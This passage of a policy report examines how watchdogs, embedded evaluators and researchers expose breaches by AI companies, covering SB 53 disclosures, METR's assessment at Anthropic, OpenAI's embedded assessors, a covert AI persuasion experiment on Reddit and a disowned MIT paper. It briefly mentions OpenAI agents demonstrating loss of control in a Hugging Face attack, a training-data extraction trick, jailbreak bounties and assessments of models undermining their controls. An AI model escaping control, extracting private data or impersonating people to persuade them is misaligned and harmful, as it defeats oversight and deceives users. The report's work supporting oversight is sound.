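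AIWI says that in the 16 anonymous cases, internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of what the insider was reporting. An employee can judge a channel inadequate without trying it, so these cases do not show that the insiders reported internally first.

The recent cases at AI companies fit the pattern only in part.

| Case | First known recipient | Did a failed internal report come first? |
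|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | OpenAI, when Kokotajlo refused to sign | Yes, according to AIWI, though it was a refusal more than a report |
| "Right to warn" letter | The public | Unclear for most signatories |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Yes |
| Warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI executives | Yes, if the New York Times account is right, but nobody has said who told the newspaper |
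| Coxon and Robinson | Unclear | Unclear |
| Axios's sources | Unclear | Possibly, because they described debates inside the companies |

Only Jones's case has a well-documented path from an internal report to a regulator. In several other cases, the employer probably already knew about the concern and disagreed with the employee about what to do. A better internal channel would not help much with such a disagreement unless it led to someone who could overrule the executives.

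The six whistleblowers AIWI names had very different outcomes. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. Krupski won both of his legal cases against Tesla and received about £10,000 in compensation, but remained unemployed.

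## Breaches raised by evaluators, watchdogs and research subjects

What outsiders can report depends on how much they can see. Most watchdogs have only the documents a company publishes. Independent researchers can also test its released products, and since the second half of 2026 a few evaluators have worked inside AI companies with access to internal data.

### Checking what companies publish

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation rests on OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety policy that SB 53 requires, which the company published in May. Under it, OpenAI assesses each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction,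 harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI places the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and the tier determines the safeguards.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety reports for these models gave a tier for any of the four dangers. OpenAI published assessments under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't cover loss of control. If so, OpenAI released Astra without a published assessment of the danger its agents had demonstrated at Hugging Face two months earlier.

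OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with the law. That might be a sufficient answer for hacking, if a rating under one policy can substitute for a tier under the other, but it does not explain the missing assessment of loss of control.

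Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the safety reports, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately. If OpenAI never assessed the models, it violated SB 53's requirement that it follow its own framework. If it assessed them and published nothing, it may have violated another requirement, that large developers publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks. A regulator could find out by asking for the assessments, but the Midas Project has no power to demand them. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and there is no public sign of a case over the missing tiers. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

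The Midas Project had made a weaker accusation in February. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The nonprofit read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model, so it settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it needed an answer. The September accusation is harder to dismiss because the dispute starts from missing results rather than the meaning of a phrase.

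### Scoring companies against their promises

Other outsiders score many companies at once. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, starting in 2023. They used a detailed scoring guide and gave credit for what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

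A company that scores zero may still have excellent security for its weights but say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore reflect both whether a company kept its promises and whether it disclosed that it had. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many elements were missing or too vague, which may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The scores don't measure whether a company followed its framework, but they do indicate how much a watchdog could check.

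The two kinds of score can mislead if people treat them as measures of good conduct. If one company makes 50 specific promises and breaks five, while another makes five vague ones and nobody can show that it broke any, a list of proven breaches would make the second company look better. The Midas Project complains that companies write the standards others use to judge them. Its public tracker, Watchtower, records changes to safety policies as well as violations. The changes matter because a company can avoid a future breach by weakening the promise first.

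### Testing products without legal risk

Researchers who test a released product can find problems that its maker has never published. In 2023, for example, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes printed text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published their findings three months later. Such a flaw can be evidence of a breach if the company had promised to protect personal data.

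This kind of research often requires people to get around a product's safeguards, which the terms of use usually forbid. The company could close their accounts or sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes to reduce these risks by adapting practices from software security, where outsiders have reported bugs for decades. Researchers would send companies standardised reports that explain how to reproduce a flaw, and would follow agreed rules for testing. Companies would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to punish researchers who followed the rules. A central body would pass each report to everyone it concerned, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

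The main objection to a safe harbour of this kind is that an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. But it would protect only people who kept to the rules, so a company could still take action against someone who stole data or published instructions for making a weapon. Companies would also have to define good faith in a way that excludes attackers but still covers researchers whose findings embarrass them.

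A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 researchers sought an exemption from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks, to study AI systems for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office advised against it, partly because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' own terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported safe harbours for outside evaluators in June 2025, but SB 53, which California passed three months later, does not include one.

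Companies have adopted parts of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but no frontier developer appears to have adopted all of it. Several large developers promise legal protection to people who report conventional security bugs, and some pay for reports about how their models behave. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of defeating a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI selected the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A programme like this may help a company repair its safeguards, but the public learns about a failure only if the company chooses to disclose it.

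### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase.

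METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

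Anthropic's public statement was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but gave readers little idea how close the company might be to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

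METR did not establish that the July models had crossed the threshold. In its main analysis, scores on a combined index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so careful people could disagree about whether the July models had crossed it. Most, but not all, of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

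The work behind these estimates took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on tests, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

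Readers have to rely on METR in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious, and resembles the danger in Ding's model that a warning leads rivals to speed up, but it also gives a company a respectable excuse to remove embarrassing evidence. METR could state where the redactions affected its conclusions, which makes such abuse harder, but it could not show anyone the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

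Earlier in the week that METR published its findings, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic was also collecting its own evidence, and companies can be sued for misleading investors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company for the full evidence.

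### The embedded assessor agreements

An **embedded assessor** is an outside evaluator with access to an AI company's staff and systems under an agreement on scope and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

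These terms were a clear improvement for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let them read only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. Anthropic has no veto under the new agreement, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

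On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them published details of their agreements, which the table compares with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
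| Scope | Risk assessments, with "employee-like" access | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Can the assessor disclose how these limits affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

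OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay may give the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a report on a breach is less useful once the company has released its next model. METR published its report on Anthropic a week after its work there ended, so an outside assessment can appear quickly even when it contains sensitive material.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will be able to study at least one internal-only model, including its unedited reasoning, but can't publish the results. Internal-only models are the systems outsiders know least about. If the staff find that OpenAI broke a safety rule while testing the model, they can include that in the complete report that goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public might never hear of the problem,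 whether or not the committee acts on it.

OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. If Transluce disagrees about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An unexplained refusal might worry readers enough that OpenAI would rather grant the request.

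### Promises of "employee-like" access

On 12 September, Sam Altman had endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the internal messaging system. She values conversations with employees because "they help you find your blind spots".

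Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee could not report a breach to them in confidence. The rule at least makes clear to employees what is allowed, unlike OpenAI's earlier policies, according to the three researchers the company dismissed in the autumn. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. The company added that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

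Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. The shortfall is well documented, since one of the assessors describes it. It is less clear that OpenAI has broken a promise, because the company calls this a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. If that access never comes, the case for calling the shortfall a breach will be much stronger.

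OpenAI has a stronger case that it is meeting a second commitment. In late September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Anthropic. One of the accord's four commitments is for companies to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors write that President Trump described the commitments as "morally binding". OpenAI says its programme fulfils the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible.

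The accord's commitment is easier to keep than Altman's because a company can meet it by working with almost any competent outsider. A company that signed but hired nobody would clearly be in breach, but one that gave its evaluator very little access might not be. The company also chooses its evaluator, as did the factories in Gujarat whose audits were so unreliable. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the government, so a bank can't choose them or send them away.

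Better access alone would not make an assessor's conclusions convincing. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis that depends on redacted data. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, not chosen by the company, check the first one's work in private.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

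Research subjects may not know that a breach has affected them. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, to test how persuasive the AI would be. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first estimated the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

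The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments, and the users had not agreed to take part in a study. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters. They also wrote that no user had raised concerns that the comments might come from AI. So over several months, the people in the experiment had almost no chance of detecting the AI comments.

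The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. Publication would have exposed the experiment anyway, so they gave up little secrecy by telling the moderators first. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it. They also said they had reviewed every comment before posting it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to prevent publication, apologise publicly and supervise such research more closely.

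The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before future experiments. But it declined to block publication, arguing that the results were important and the risks to users minimal. In 2024, its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding and the university did not make sure the researchers followed it.

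The moderators achieved more by going public. They described the experiment to the forum's users on 26 April, and journalists soon reported it. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish.

The moderators had excellent evidence, but all of it came from the researchers, who had identified the accounts and explained what they had done. Without this self-report, the moderators would have had to notice that scattered comments from many accounts had a common source. They also could not measure the harm. The university judged it minimal, but some users may have shared painful experiences with an account they believed belonged to a fellow victim.

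### The paper MIT disowned

In the other case, an outsider had only a paper as evidence. In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* online. It described an experiment in which a large American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, one team at a time in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper attracted wide attention, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

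The Wall Street Journal later reported that a computer scientist with experience in materials science contacted Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have achieved such gains. The two economists could not resolve his doubts and took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which was considering the paper, and the website hosting the paper to withdraw it. The student had already left the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so the public does not know whether the experiment happened in some form.

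The computer scientist knew enough about the field to see that the results were implausible, which economists reading the same paper had missed, but he did not prove misconduct. His questions had an effect because he put them to people who had supported the work but were willing to doubt it, and who could go to an institution with authority over the student. If he had posted his doubts anonymously, the student could have answered that the company's identity was confidential, and outsiders could not have checked.

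### Evidence and the power to act on it

Each of these outsiders lacked something that only the organisation at fault, or someone with authority over it, could provide.

| Outsider | What it could show | What it could not compel |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | OpenAI's safety reports gave no risk tiers | OpenAI to reveal whether it had assigned any |
| Wang and colleagues | Which companies had disclosed how they kept their promises | The others to disclose anything |
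| Researchers who test products | How a released model fails | The company to repair it or admit a breach |
| METR at Anthropic | The public report left out important doubts | Anthropic to publish the evidence |
| Reddit moderators | The researchers broke the forum's rules | The university to block publication |
| Critic of the MIT paper | The results were implausible | The student to produce the data |

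Stronger evidence did not reliably bring a stronger response. The critic of the MIT paper had some of the weakest evidence, yet MIT disowned the paper within about four months. Anyone can check the Midas Project's main factual claim online, but no authority is known to have required OpenAI to explain it. MIT could investigate its own student, and Reddit could threaten legal action over the use of its site. State attorneys general, Congress and the courts are among the bodies with comparable authority over an AI developer. They can demand documents but have many other matters to handle.

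A watchdog can make it easier for regulators to act by asking for something small and specific. California's attorney general would not need a team of AI experts to request the risk tiers for three named models. A claim that a company has underestimated how fast AI is improving its own research would take far more work to check, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach an uncertain answer. Evaluators with privileged access could help by naming the withheld documents that would settle a question, even when they can't reveal the contents, so that an official with subpoena power would know what to request.
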